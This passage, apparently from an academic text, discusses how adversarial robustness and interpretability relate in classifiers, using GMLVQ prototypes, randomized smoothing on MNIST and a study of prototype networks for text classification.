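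The argument works for photographs, where people are good judges of what has changed. It is much weaker for a steroid profile, because a doctor can't tell from 32 numbers which changes should matter. A classifier of such data can be fragile and still easy to explain. In the GMLVQ example with Ω = diag(0.1, 10), anyone can calculate from the two prototypes and the two weights which small change would change the predicted class.

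A model can also be robust without being interpretable. Randomized smoothing, for example, can make a network robust but leaves it just as opaque. On MNIST, one smoothed network was at least as robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.58 as a GLVQ classifier, whose prototypes anyone can inspect.

The rule that a model should change its answer only when a person would is also incomplete, because a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies it. A useful model must also change its answer whenever a person would, and the usual robustness tests don't check this.

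Making a model easier to inspect can make it less robust. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Text Classification*, found that prototype networks for text withstood attacks better than ordinary language models. The advantage shrank when the networks had few prototypes, which is also when they are easiest to inspect.
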